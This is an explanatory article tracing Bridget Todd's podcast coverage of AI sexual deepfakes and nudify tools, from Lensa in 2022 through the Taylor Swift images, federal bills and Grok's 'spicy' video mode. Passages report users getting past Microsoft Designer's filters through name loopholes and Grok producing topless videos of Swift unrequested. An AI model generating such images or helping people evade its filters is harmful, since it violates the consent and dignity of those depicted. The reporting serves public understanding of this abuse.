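# Bridget Todd's coverage of sexual deepfakes and AI "nudify" tools

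## Bridget Todd, the podcast, and what sexual deepfakes are

Bridget Todd is a podcaster and digital activist who created There Are No Girls on the Internet, a technology podcast about people most technology coverage leaves out. One of its recurring subjects is sexual deepfakes, which are realistic sexual or nude images or videos of real people, made or altered with AI without their consent. The podcast first approached the subject in December 2022. Its coverage continued through January 2024, when such images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across the social network X, and past January 2026, when X users used the site's chatbot, Grok, to remove the clothes from women in photographs on a mass scale.

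Researchers and lawmakers usually group these images under the broader term "nonconsensual intimate imagery", which covers sexual images of a person, real or fake, that someone shares without that person's consent. In the Lawfare podcast *Consent in the Age of AI*, DiResta, Klonick and colleagues (2026) explain that people who study the subject have dropped the older phrase, "revenge porn", because pornography implies consent and revenge is only sometimes the motive.

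### Todd's work

The podcast, There Are No Girls on the Internet, began in 2020. Its title is an old internet joke, and the hosts of Unladylike's *Disinformation + Digital Blackface* introduced Todd as someone out to debunk the stereotype behind it, that the internet is a boys' club. According to the podcast's website, its premise is that marginalized people have been at the forefront of technology from the beginning but their stories are overlooked. Play Podcasts' directory listing, *There Are No Girls on the Internet*, showed 412 episodes by mid-May 2026.

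Some episodes cover one subject, often with a guest who has experienced or studied it. The others are news roundups, in which Todd and a co-host, usually one of the show's producers, discuss several of the week's technology stories. The roundups rely on other people's reporting, and their show notes (the published episode descriptions) are mostly links to it.

Todd came to this work through advocacy. She was director of communications at UltraViolet, a gender-justice organization. The Family Online Safety Institute's profile *Bridget Todd* describes regular meetings with the leadership of Reddit, Twitter, Facebook and TikTok to press for safer policies. In Crooked Media's *Read Out Loud (with Bridget Todd)* (2022), an interview with the activist DeRay Mckesson, Todd recalled that everyone on her side of the table at those meetings was a woman, a queer person or a person of color. She said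 these people were doing most of the work of making the platforms safer, while the usual story was that straight white men built the internet for themselves.

In the same interview, Todd explained why she thinks online harm falls hardest on women, people of color and LGBTQ people. Bad actors, she argued, target people by identity and exploit fears rooted in their history. Her example was a WhatsApp message from the 2020 election that falsely warned voters they would have to take off their masks at the polls. She thought it worked on Black Southerners because they had reason to fear both obstruction at the polls and COVID. She also argued that platforms ignore the people who notice such campaigns. Around 2014, Shafiqah Hudson, a Black woman, uncovered a network of Twitter accounts whose owners were posing as Black women. Twitter did nothing when Hudson reported it, which Todd attributed to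 who was reporting. According to Todd, a Senate inquiry later found that Russian interference around the 2016 election had targeted no group more than Black users.

None of these examples concerns sexual images, and a few examples can't establish that one group suffers more than another. But they show that Todd looks for causes beyond individual wrongdoers. When discussing people who faked videos from Ukraine to collect donations, she said that "obviously these individual bad actors are to blame, but it's also systemic", and went on to name the platforms that made the grift easy.

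In 2022 she still had some faith in those platforms. She praised Reddit, which had earned the best grade on an UltraViolet report card, and TikTok, which had just banned deadnaming (calling a transgender person by a former name). Four years later, in 404 Media's *The Tragedy and Ecstasy of AI Companions (with Bridget Todd)*, she described technology companies as ones "who we know cannot be trusted".

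That second interview was about her audiobook, *Love at First Prompt*, which Simon & Schuster released on July 14, 2026. Todd wrote it with Michael Amato, a social scientist who also works on the podcast, and it covers people's romantic, friendly and therapeutic relationships with chatbots. She told the journalist Julio Ricardo Varela, in *Bridget Todd and the Business of AI Intimacy*, that she had begun by judging the users and "wasn't really applying any scrutiny to the companies at all". Sexual imagery came up once, when Todd said that payment processors refuse to work with sex workers online but did not abandon X en masse when Grok could make erotic images. Her complaint is about who sets the rules for sexual content, and it applies whether or not the person pictured consented to the image.

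### How the images came to be made

Fake pornography is decades older than AI. The modern kind dates from 2017, when an anonymous Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting videos in which software had put the faces of famous women onto the bodies of porn performers. (VICE's *'You Feel So Violated'* gives the date as late 2018, but VICE's first report on that user appeared in December 2017.) The software learned a face from a set of photographs and then placed it over the performer's face, frame by frame. This took some technical confidence, a capable computer and patience. The targets did not have to be famous. In Deep Background's *Brave New Planet*, a podcast on the early period, users of the technique tell each other that thirty pictures of an ex are enough, which is fewer than many ordinary social media accounts hold.

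Nudify tools are apps, websites or chatbot functions that turn an ordinary photo of a clothed person into a fake nude or near-nude. They need one picture instead of thirty, and far less skill. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told DiResta and colleagues that such a site typically runs on an open-weight image model, meaning one whose files anyone can download and alter, which the operator has specialized for undressing people. Once the operator has done this difficult part, each customer only has to upload a picture and press a button.

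Redmiles has also studied people who do the work themselves. Her team interviewed 28 members of online communities that make sexual content with AI. The members were training one another, although researchers had assumed that making this content took a background in computer science. Three of the 28 talked about making nonconsensual images, and several more had turned down requests for them. People who agree to speak to a researcher are probably better behaved than those who don't, so three in 28 is not a reliable estimate of the true rate.

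Much of this activity uses small add-on files that teach a general image model to reproduce a particular person. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) counted 33,804 add-ons with a tag for identifiable people, about 15% of its dataset. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that 44.3% of the add-ons shared for one popular image model in December 2024 were for depicting identifiable people. Neither figure counts sexual images, since the same add-on can also be used to put a person's face on a film poster. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found 289 public requests offering a reward for deepfakes of women and 31 for deepfakes of men. Only 23 of the 289 were openly sexual, but a file made for a non-sexual request could still be used later to make sexual images.

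Once chatbots included image generators, users no longer needed a separate website either. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a May 2025 report by 404 Media that Grok would remove women's clothes from photos in public on X. A user only had to type a request beneath a photo a woman had posted, and the result appeared where she and her followers would see it.

### Who the targets are, and what it does to them

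The most quoted statistic in this field, that 96% of deepfakes are pornographic, comes from a 2019 report by Henry Ajder and colleagues. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives that date and adds that everything on the five most popular sites for pornographic deepfakes targeted women. A 2023 report by the company Home Security Heroes, cited in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, put the share at 98%, with women making up 99% of the victims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives the 96% figure but omits its year.

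Both percentages are the pornographic share of the deepfake videos that researchers could find online, so they don't measure the number of victims. If the researchers had found 100 videos and 96 were pornographic fakes of the same singer, the share would be 96% but there would be only one victim. The percentages also leave out still pictures and anything that stayed on a phone or in a group chat, which is where a fake nude of a classmate is likely to be. The people in the 2019 sample were hardly typical either. *Deepfake pornography as a male gaze on fan culture* (2022) quotes Ajder's finding that all but 1% of those in the pornographic videos were actresses and musicians. The percentage could fall while the abuse grew, if the number of harmless AI videos grew faster. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* describes the 2019 figure more broadly, as a share of "all deepfake content online".

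*Behind the Deepfake* (2024) summarizes the largest early attempt to measure how many people are victims, an online survey that Asher Flynn and colleagues ran in 2019 with 6,109 people aged 16 to 64 in the UK, Australia and New Zealand. Of the respondents, 14.1% said that someone had made, shared or threatened to share a fake or altered sexual image of them. Men reported higher rates than women, both as victims and as perpetrators. The question covered any digitally altered image, including "cheapfakes" made with simple editing and no AI. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) cites a survey with a narrower question, in which only 1.2% of people reported being the subject of a nude or sexual deepfake. That rate was also higher among men.

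This seems to conflict with the claim that the abuse overwhelmingly targets women. The discrepancy is surely due partly to the two methods measuring different things. Video counts cover what strangers publish for an audience, where nearly all the victims are women. Surveys also cover jokes among friends and blackmail, which men may well experience as often as women do. But surveys can miss victims too, because, as Redmiles pointed out to DiResta and colleagues, a person may never discover that an image exists. If makers keep pictures of women to themselves more often than pictures of men, self-reports will understate the harm to women, but nobody has measured whether they do. There is strong evidence that women are the main targets of public deepfake pornography. The evidence on the tools is also strong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which the vast majority of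 nudify apps explicitly targeted women. It is much less certain how many private individuals have become victims, and of which sex.

The *International AI Safety Report* cites a nationally representative survey of 1,403 UK adults in which women were significantly more likely than men to say they feared becoming a target of deepfake pornography.

Research on how sexual deepfakes affect people is mostly small and recent. For *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, researchers interviewed 15 victims and 10 perpetrators across Australia by video call in June 2024. They chose Australia partly because its online safety regulator can order platforms to remove such images, with penalties for refusing. Such interviews can reveal motives and consequences in detail, but they can't show how common either is. As late as October 2026, Flynn, Eaton and colleagues wrote in *There is nothing fake about the harm* that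 limited research had examined whether sexual deepfakes cause harm distinct from that of other image-based abuse.

### Before 2024

Todd's podcast came to the subject indirectly, through a fad. In December 2022 many people were posting stylized portraits of themselves on Facebook, made by an app called Lensa that required ten to twenty photographs and a payment. In There Are No Girls on the Internet's *What is with those AI images all over Facebook right now?* (2022), Todd admits that she was collecting her own pictures until the app asked for a credit card. Her guest was Azariah Cole-Shephard, an electrical engineer who had written a popular Twitter thread urging people to delete Lensa.

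Todd and Cole-Shephard discussed the app's sexualized output early and at length. Cole-Shephard said people submitted headshots and got back bare-chested pictures of themselves, which none of them had agreed to. Todd brought up a Wired article by Olivia Snow, who got a sexualized image of herself as a child from the app, and a woman on Twitter who got realistic renderings of her own breasts. Todd also noticed that the app lightened skin, slimmed noses and made women look more conventionally sexual. Cole-Shephard blamed the training images and the people who chose them.

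These users had at least uploaded their own faces, but Cole-Shephard's stronger warning was about people uploading someone else's. She said the app didn't filter uploads, so somebody could give it pictures of a former partner and use the results for blackmail or harassment, without the special knowledge that deepfakes then required. She recalled that when she wrote this on Twitter, one person replied that it meant "free nudes for all of us". Her warning fairly describes the nudify business, and she gave it before most people had heard of such apps. She complained about the lack of regulation, but her practical advice was for users to read the terms of service, delete the app and pay a human artist, which wouldn't help a woman whose ex had uploaded photos of her.

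Seven weeks later, the older kind of deepfake made news. WIRED's *The Debate on Deepfake Porn Misses the Point* (2023) reports that on January 26, 2023, viewers of Brandon Ewing, who streams on Twitch as Atrioc, spotted a website on his screen. The site sold deepfake pornography of women who also streamed on Twitch, several of them his friends and colleagues, and he had paid for access. The women included QTCinderella, who had more than 800,000 followers and was planning an awards show at the time. Strangers began sending her the pictures before she understood what had happened.

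She told VICE that the images brought back an eating disorder and the feelings she had after being sexually assaulted as a child. "It is so convincingly my body, but not my body," she said. The pictures hurt her even though she knew they were fake, and her family had seen them too. When the commentator Ben Shapiro used her distress to argue that all pornography is exploitative, she replied that she supported sex work and that the problem was the lack of consent.

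The maker apologized and took the material down, but others had already copied it. QTCinderella had vowed to sue, but the lawyers she consulted agreed that she could do little. California, Virginia and Texas had laws against malicious deepfakes, and most states punished the spread of nonconsensual pornography. But a victim still had to bring and pay for a case against people who mostly posted anonymously, and the obvious remedy, taking down the site, had already happened. Twitch set out its position on such images on March 7, more than a month after the stream, as Kotaku noted in *Twitch Finally Addresses Porn Deepfake Scandal Over A Month Later* (2023).

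That autumn the podcast covered deepfakes in two successive news roundups. The show notes for September 29, 2023, which Play Podcasts' *There Are No Girls on the Internet* reproduces, link to a report on a bill that would have made harmful deepfakes a crime. A week later, There Are No Girls on the Internet released *Grace Hopper Celebration Kens ruin Barbieland; Is Instagram ruining the outdoors?*, whose full title also includes "Nudify apps are a real problem". Its notes link to an account of a Spanish police investigation into AI-made nudes of young girls. That same week, the legal scholar Clare McGlynn (2023) wrote in *Deepfake Nudes and Why Google Must Act* that boys there had made the images from the girls' ordinary social media pictures.

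## 2024: the Taylor Swift images and the first calls for a federal law

On Wednesday, January 24, 2024, sexually explicit AI images of Taylor Swift flooded X, formerly Twitter. The same kind of abuse in Spain four months earlier had targeted girls the public did not know.

### What happened on X

One post from a verified account drew more than 45 million views and 24,000 reposts, according to a report in The Verge quoted in Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*. *Can Anything Stop The Deepfakes?* (Saner, 2024) gives 47 million views. The post stayed up for about 17 hours before X suspended the account, and by then other accounts had reposted the images. In some regions X listed "Taylor Swift AI" as a trending topic, which showed the phrase to users who hadn't searched for it. The host of a podcast interview in The Nation (2024) recalled that the images also reached Instagram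 and Facebook.

X's rules prohibited the post. But the site allows consensual pornography, so its staff have to tell permitted material from abuse. Platformer pointed out that Elon Musk had dismantled the teams that did this work. X blocked searches for Swift's name as an emergency measure, then restored them the following Monday and promised to "continue to be vigilant", according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The block was crude because it also hid innocent posts about Swift, and it did nothing about copies people had already saved.

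The news site 404 Media traced the images to a Telegram group dedicated to abusive pictures of women, where its reporters had seen the same files a day earlier. Members used at least one free Microsoft tool, Designer, which makes pictures from written descriptions. This is good evidence of the group's methods, but slightly weaker evidence for the claim that soon circulated, that Designer had made the Swift images. Microsoft's terms prohibited nonconsensual nudes, but according to Fortune (2024), users got around them through loopholes, one of which involved celebrities' names. Microsoft blocked the relevant keywords within hours, but Platformer expected free open-source tools to produce more realistic images soon.

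Renée DiResta, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, wrote that researchers had foreseen this years in advance and had said so on many panels. 404 Media's reporters, who had covered the subject since before the word "deepfake" existed, predicted in *The Taylor Swift Deepfakes Disaster Threatens to Change the Internet* that such images would not stop "until something far worse happens".

### Todd's episode

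The next week, Todd's podcast, There Are No Girls on the Internet, devoted an episode to the images, *Taylor Swift Twitter deep fakes are everyone’s problem*. Only the show notes preserve its argument, and there is no record of what Todd said. According to the notes, which don't mention a specific bill, the images "are a threat to all of us", and "It’s time for real cultural and legislative change."

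The notes link to 404 Media's report on Microsoft and to an NBC News interview with Xochitl Gomez, a 17-year-old actor in Marvel films, whose question "Why is this allowed?" became the headline. The Mary Sue reports that Gomez had found explicit deepfakes of herself on X and that X would not remove them. She spoke about it days before the Swift images appeared. Her experience supports the episode's title better than Swift's does, because she couldn't get the pictures taken down even though she was a minor and well known enough for a national news interview.

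Two other links relate to Joy Buolamwini, the computer scientist who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harms caused by AI. One leads to the League's website and the other to an earlier episode of the podcast with Buolamwini, about President Biden's executive order on AI. Todd's show was evidently treating the Swift images as part of a problem that extended beyond X, in which companies release AI systems and leave other people to deal with the damage.

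The notes don't explain what cultural change would involve. Todd gave some idea of it that April in *Tom Holland should speak up in Romeo + Juliet harassment* (2024), a There Are No Girls on the Internet news roundup available as a transcript. She was discussing racist abuse of Francesca Amewudah-Rivers, a Black actor cast as Juliet in London. Todd said that "loud, clear public support is the only thing that works" and that Amewudah-Rivers's white co-star should provide some of it, so that the burden did not fall on other Black women. She wasn't discussing deepfakes, but if she would apply the same standard to them, she would think the people around a victim have a duty to speak up, whatever the law says.

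### What fame changed

The episode was right that the threat extends to everyone, but the Swift images alone were weak evidence for it. An image generator can draw Swift from her name because it has learned from huge numbers of captioned photographs of her. Typing a classmate's name into Designer would not have produced the classmate's face. Private individuals faced a different danger, from nudify tools that work from an uploaded photo, and there was already plenty of evidence for that. Fortune noted that high school boys had made and passed around fake nudes of female classmates the previous October. Platformer described groups on the forum 4chan who watched livestreams from municipal courtrooms and made fake nudes of women who took the witness stand.

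The response to the images was highly unusual. Swift's fans did most of the mass-reporting, according to Saner. By Friday the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, had called the images alarming. The White House also wanted Congress to consider legislation, Fortune (2024) reported, and Microsoft's chief executive answered questions about the images on NBC News. Ms. Magazine's *If It Can Happen to Taylor Swift, It Can Happen to Any of Us* (2024) observed that most women don't have fans to defend them in this way. They also lack the time and money for a lawsuit, and few law firms take these cases for free. GZERO Media contrasted Swift with a teenager whose classmates are sharing a fake of her and who won't have a crowd of strangers to help.

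Swift's fame did not prevent the images or even get them removed quickly. It also made the harm larger, because an unknown woman's picture would not have drawn 45 million views. A fake of a schoolgirl may reach only a few dozen people, but she will have to keep going to class with them.

Four weeks after the Swift case, an explicit deepfake video of Bobbi Althoff also spread on X. Althoff hosted a popular podcast and had more than 7 million TikTok followers. Todd's podcast covered the case in a February news roundup, but the fullest account is Saliba's (2024) ABC News article, *Podcaster Bobbi Althoff is the latest target of explicit deepfakes*. Althoff saw her name trending on X and assumed it was about her show, or a mistake. Then her team called to ask whether the video was real. Users were offering a link to it in return for comments and reposts, which spread it further, and researcher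 Genevieve Oh counted more than 6.5 million views.

After the Swift images, X had claimed a "zero-tolerance policy towards such content". But 12 hours after Althoff's name began trending, Oh could still find copies of the video there. Saliba writes that anyone could see the Swift images were fabricated, whereas the Althoff video was almost indistinguishable from a real one and people passed it around as a leak. Althoff had to tell the public and her own colleagues that the woman in it was not her.

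In *Taylor Swift, Deepfakes, and the First Amendment*, a 2024 article published by Georgetown Law, Sturges explains that American public figures who sue for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Private individuals face a lower bar. Sturges thinks Swift could probably have proved actual malice, which seems right, since whoever makes a fake knows that it's fake. But defamation law protects people against false claims of fact, and an image that everyone recognizes as fabricated may not count as one. Like QTCinderella a year earlier, Swift also had no obvious person to sue and no federal law written for such cases.

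### Ordinary women as the easier targets

In the April roundup, Todd herself said that "it is not just celebrities who are being targeted here". She was discussing a 404 Media investigation of people who ran Instagram accounts for AI-generated models. They downloaded videos of real models and sex workers, replaced each woman's face with an invented one, and used the results to sell subscriptions. Most sexual deepfakes instead put a real person's face on someone else's body. Todd described the women's bodies, labor and videos as stolen to make money for somebody else.

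Todd passed on one detail that is more persuasive than anything in the Swift case. Instructional videos on YouTube advised people to steal from small accounts because that made detection less likely, so a woman's obscurity was a reason to choose her. Todd blamed the men who did it. After reading out some of their comments, she argued that they felt a mixture of lust and disgust, wanting the material but resenting women for earning money from it. The comments show that some viewers thought this way, but not how common the attitude is. Her co-host, Mike, observed that profit explained most of the behavior.

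In the same episode, Todd showed little patience with platforms. Instagram had announced that it would blur nude images in teenagers' private messages to combat blackmail. Todd granted that this was better than nothing, but saw a company that favored "quick fixes to signal that they're doing something". Mike added that if Instagram could detect nudity this well, its failure to act on other harmful material "is a choice, not some sort of technical limitation", and Todd completely agreed. Mike's argument goes a little too far for sexual deepfakes, because software that recognizes a naked body cannot tell whether the woman consented, and consent is what matters on X, which allows pornography. The argument is stronger against Instagram, which restricts nudity anyway.

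Todd also explained the subject as a guest on another show, in the iHeartPodcasts episode *Deep Fakes 101*. According to its description, the episode covered deepfakes, "cheap fakes", their effect on women, and what companies were doing about them "(or not)". It was prompted by "some high profile recent cases and a long history of non-high profile cases". The description doesn't name the cases, so the recent ones could be those of Swift and Althoff or of the Twitch streamers in 2023.

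### Two bills

When the Swift images appeared, about ten states had laws on deepfakes, but there was no federal law against sexual deepfakes. Sturges reports that making or sharing them was a crime in Georgia, Hawaii, Texas and Virginia, and that victims could sue in California and Illinois. Two federal bills soon dominated the discussion.

Representative Joe Morelle had introduced the Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act in May 2023, but it had stalled. Senators proposed a second bill, the DEFIANCE Act (Disrupt Explicit Forged Images and Non-Consensual Edits), within a week of the Swift images. It would give people a federal right to sue for damages over intimate "digital forgeries" that depict them without their consent, as Robertson (2024) reported in The Verge. Taylor Owen, a media scholar at McGill University, said the main difference is that Morelle's bill "goes a step further"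 and adds criminal liability.

The difference matters most to people without money. To use a right to sue, a victim must find the maker and pay a lawyer, and the right is worth little against a teenage boy with few assets. Under a criminal law, the police and prosecutors do that work at public expense, if they take the case. Todd's argument that everyone is at risk therefore supports something like Morelle's bill, or at least having both remedies. However, in her notes she asks only for "legislative change", and the federal proposal she discussed in the April roundup was a consumer privacy bill.

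Both bills were aimed at individuals. Neither posed much risk to X, which had left the post up for 17 hours, because Section 230, a 1996 law, generally shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Courts have read the law broadly. Sturges explains that they have treated leaving material up as part of a publisher's ordinary work, so a platform that ignores a victim's removal request is usually not liable. Sturges raises the possibility of an exception that would give platforms a reasonable period to remove an image before they lost their protection.

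Owen wanted to target amplification instead. He argued that people could make such fakes long before 2024, and that the real damage came from showing them to millions. X's trending list had promoted the Swift images, so X had done more than host them. His argument fits what happened to Swift and Althoff well, but it is much less useful for a girl whose classmates are sending her picture around a group chat, where no algorithm promotes anything. A duty to remove images on request would help her more, provided she knows where they are.

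### The free speech objection

Fake images are a form of expression, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to punish expression, even when it is false or offensive. Sturges quotes a privacy lawyer, Evan Enzer, who said that phony images can be protected speech "depending on the situation and the people involved". If a law is broad enough to cover a crude picture that mocks a politician, officials could use it against satire.

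One reply is that much of this material is obscene, and the First Amendment does not protect obscenity. Under the test that the Supreme Court set out in *Miller v. California* in 1973, a work is obscene if it meets three conditions:

- By the standards of the community, the average person would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex.
- It shows sexual conduct, as state law defines it, in a patently offensive way.
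- As a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The hardcore images of Swift would probably qualify. Nudify tools typically produce a fake nude of a girl just standing there, which might not qualify because it may show no sexual conduct. Community standards are also awkward to apply online. A federal appeals court once objected that applying them there would subject every web page to the rules of the most restrictive community in the country.

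The better reply is based on the subject's lack of consent. In 2022 Indiana's supreme court rejected a First Amendment challenge to the state's law against sharing real intimate images without permission. Sturges describes a growing push for courts to treat sexual deepfakes the same way. This approach fits what victims complain of, and it works whether or not the image is obscene or anyone believes it is real. Its weakness is that laws on real images protect private facts about what someone's body looks like or what they did in private, and a fake doesn't reveal any. Supporters have to argue that using a person's likeness in sexual images without permission is an injury in itself. QTCinderella's account of her own experience, a year before the Swift images, is strong evidence that it is. A law limited to explicit images of identifiable people who did not consent would also leave nearly all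 political satire unaffected.

### What became of the bills

Some commentators hoped that Swift's fans would push Congress to act. Graham, writing for Vanderbilt Law School, pointed to 2022, when the fans' anger over Ticketmaster's botched sale of her concert tickets made ticketing a political issue. The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act unanimously in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended, so it lapsed, as did Morelle's bill. When Swift wrote about her fears of AI during that autumn's presidential campaign, Brookings was still complaining of "the absence of congressional action".

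Sponsors reintroduced both bills in 2025. That May, a different bill, the Take It Down Act, became law. It made publishing sexual deepfakes a federal crime, which was much of what Morelle had wanted. The new law did not include a right for victims to sue, which the DEFIANCE Act would create. The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act again in January 2026.

Paris Hilton then urged the House to do the same, alongside Representatives Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat, and Laurel Lee, a Republican. Two years after the Swift images, the bill's supporters were again relying on a celebrity to argue on behalf of everyone else. Hilton said more than 100,000 explicit images of her had circulated without her consent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Paris Hilton Is the Legal Voice We Need for Deepfake Concerns*.

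The DEFIANCE Act was still under discussion in July 2026, on the *On with Kara Swisher* episode "Deepfake abuse panel, featuring Laurie Segall". Joanne Chu, a victim with fewer than 3,000 followers, said there that "it doesn't matter if you're famous or you're not". The lawyer Carrie Goldberg called the platforms "the worst guys" and wanted victims to be able to get justice against them as well as individuals. The last confirmed step for the DEFIANCE Act is the Senate vote of January 2026, and for Morelle's bill, its reintroduction in 2025. Whether either had moved further by December 2026 is uncertain.

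## 2025: nudify tools, Grok's "spicy" mode and the Take It Down Act

Less than three months after the Take It Down Act became law, Grok, the chatbot on X, made topless videos of Taylor Swift for a journalist who had not asked for nudity. There Are No Girls on the Internet covered the story in its news roundup of August 8, 2025, and discussed sexual images in three more roundups before the end of November. The written record of all four is their show notes, which don't include what Todd said on air.

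### Grok's "spicy" mode

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had just released Grok Imagine, a feature that drew pictures from a written request and turned them into short videos. Users chose among four video presets, one of which was "spicy". In The Verge's *Grok’s ‘spicy’ video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025), the journalist Jess Weatherbed describes a first attempt with the tool. Weatherbed asked for Swift "celebrating Coachella with the boys" and got more than 30 pictures. After picking one of Swift in a skirt and halter top, Weatherbed selected "spicy" and entered a birth year, which Grok did not check. In the resulting video, Swift tore off her clothes and danced in a thong.

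Grok had some filters. When Weatherbed asked outright for nude pictures, it returned blank squares. It would draw realistic children but did not animate them sexually in any test. Some "spicy" videos of Swift stopped at suggestive dancing, though several removed most of her clothes. One journalist's trial can't show how often this happened, but it does show that xAI knew how to block nudity and still sold a preset that added it. Firstpost's *Grok’s at it again* (2025) reports that the legal scholar Clare McGlynn told the BBC the result was "by design". That seems a fair description of the preset, even if nobody at xAI had Swift in mind.

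The show notes for There Are No Girls on the Internet's *AOC and Taylor Swift AI Deepfakes; TeaOnHer App; Crypto Bros Harass WNBA* link to a Mashable article on the missing guardrails and refer listeners to the 2024 episode about Swift. The comparison reflects worse on Musk than on Microsoft. In 2024, people had to get around Microsoft's rules to make such images, which they then posted on X. By August 2025, Musk's xAI owned X and also supplied a tool that depicted Swift undressed without requiring a workaround.

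The same roundup covered a fake video of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez talking about an advertisement featuring the actress Sydney Sweeney. The former CNN host Chris Cuomo believed the video was real and, according to the notes, still demanded that she answer for it after learning it was fake.

### Policies that prohibit the harm

xAI's own rules banned "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner". The next relevant roundup, listed on September 6, had a theme that fits this well: technology companies saying, "Our policies prohibit the harm that is rampant on our platform!" The notes for There Are No Girls on the Internet's *Joe Rogan falls for AI deepfake; Elon Musk ignores abuse victim* apply it to several companies. One story was about Meta, which had made flirtatious chatbots of celebrities without their permission.

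Another was about a survivor of child sexual abuse who was pleading with Musk and X to take down photographs of the abuse. These photographs were real, not deepfakes. A platform can compute a hash, or digital fingerprint, of a known photograph and automatically block matching copies, but a new deepfake has no hash on file. Leaving up known abuse photographs is therefore harder to excuse than missing a new deepfake.

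Meta had a similar gap between rules and practice. In June 2025 it announced action against nudify apps. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and online harm, later searched Meta's public ad library. ISD's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) reports more than 600 identical ads for nudify tools that ran on Facebook and Instagram in the UK between April and July 2025. Some of those ads may predate the announcement, but Meta had the chance to review them before accepting payment.

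Scale partly excuses a platform for user posts that break its rules, because some will always appear among billions of posts even if the company is trying to prevent them. That excuse is much weaker for ads, and it doesn't apply to a video that the company's own software made at the press of a button.

### The trade in nudify tools

The Halloween roundup, listed on November 1, included ISD's first study of nudify tools. The episode's notes also link to a report on men who used Meta's camera glasses to film massage workers without consent.

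*The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* (Puglielli and Craanen, 2025) started with tools ISD already knew, then used SimilarWeb, a service that estimates web traffic, to find sites with similar audiences, search terms and incoming links. It identified 31 active sites with a combined 20.7 million visits in May 2025. The smallest had 375 visits and the largest almost 4 million. For comparison, MrDeepFakes, once the largest site for deepfake pornography, had 17 million visits a month at its peak, according to On with Kara Swisher. Visit counts don't show how many images people made, since one person can visit repeatedly or leave without making anything.

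The researchers then tested how easily a newcomer could find the tools. Using a new browser account in the UK, they typed "deepnude", "nudify" and "undress app" into three search engines. On Bing, the top result for each term was a nudify tool, and every result for "undress app" led to one. Google and Yahoo each showed at least one route to a tool in the first 20 results for each term.

Puglielli and Craanen also counted 410,592 mentions of the 31 tools on social media, forums, blogs and review sites between June 2020 and July 2025. More than 70% were on X, where many looked like automated advertising. Some ads used the names of defunct apps as hashtags to catch people searching for them. They concluded that X was a major source of users for the tools, but mentions are a poor measure of that, especially if many are automated. In ISD's 2026 follow-up, social media accounted for only 3.6% of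 traffic to the ten most popular sites, while search brought 25% and links from other sites 16.1%. More than half was direct, which usually means people typed the address or had saved it. YouTube also sent more visitors to nudify tools than X did (1.82 million versus 1.3 million).

The follow-up figures suggest that most customers already know where to find these tools. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* likewise describes steady repeat customers, and popular services that depend more on referrals from adult sites than on social media ads. Removing nudify tools from X and search engines would do little to stop those customers, though it would do more to stop a curious teenager looking for such a tool for the first time.

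The follow-up found 181 sites with over 40 million unique visitors a month, and the most popular had 9 million. The sixfold increase in a year isn't a reliable measure of the trade's growth, because ISD had widened its search to include face-swapping, video and clothes-editing tools, and reported visitors instead of visits. The sites typically gave away a few images and then charged as little as $1 per image. Many displayed the logos of mainstream payment companies but routed the money through cryptocurrency intermediaries, so pressure on card companies, which Todd later said had failed to abandon X, may achieve less against these sites than the logos suggest.

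News coverage can send customers to the tools. Puglielli and Craanen found that after a June 2019 article about DeepNude, an early nudify app, requests involving it on 4chan jumped to 4,705 mentions in a week. Searches for another app rose in 2021 when the British politician Maria Miller called for a ban. A podcast on the subject faces the same risk, which it can reduce by not naming working tools.

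### How the tools reach schools

A student can make a fake nude of a classmate with a photo from her social media account and a nudify tool found through a search engine. With a free trial, the student doesn't even need a payment card. Only two of the 163 nudify sites that ISD could reach from the UK in April 2026 verified that users were over 18. Common search terms also brought up nudify apps in Apple's and Google's app stores as late as March 2026, but the same searches no longer did in June.

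Sexual deepfakes also spread on ordinary messaging apps. *Take It Down or Take It Too Far?* (Greeno, 2025) opens with a case in which someone turned innocent social media pictures of girls into pornographic ones and sent them to classmates on Snapchat. The girls lived in fear, and their parents felt helpless. Carrie Goldberg, the victims' lawyer, told *On with Kara Swisher* in July 2026 that the abuse had reached middle schools over roughly the past year and that the offenders often thought they were playing a prank.

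Another recent figure from that program is that one in eight teenagers personally knows someone who has been a target. It shows that the abuse is familiar to teenagers, but it can't be converted into a number of victims, because everyone in a school of 500 may know the same girl whose picture went around. It also doesn't separate girls from boys among the targets, or classmates from strangers among the perpetrators, so it remains uncertain how many girls have been targeted by classmates.

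There is better evidence that nudify tools have outlasted the initial alarm about them. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* called them "as entrenched as ever" two years after the early school cases, despite the closure of MrDeepFakes in 2025. The closure removed a place to publish images but did not stop boys from making them and sending them to friends.

### Megan Thee Stallion

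On November 21, There Are No Girls on the Internet covered deepfakes of the rapper Megan Thee Stallion in *Meg Thee Stallion fights deepfakes; Wicked's weird press*. The episode notes describe her as the target of "racist, sexist deepfakes" and link to an NBC News report about her response to an explicit deepfake on X. They don't explain how the racism and sexism were connected.

An episode from that June about AI videos on TikTok that portrayed Black women through racist stereotypes comes closer to an explanation. The episode notes compare the videos with 19th-century minstrel shows, which Todd had studied in graduate school. Some people, according to the notes, were using the videos to affirm a climate hostile to Black women. By the same reasoning, a sexual deepfake of a Black woman can invite racist contempt as well as sexual humiliation. Similarly, ISD says that racial and religious targeting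 may compound online abuse of Muslim and migrant women. However, the common counts of deepfakes are broken down by sex and not by race, so they can't show whether Black women are targeted more often.

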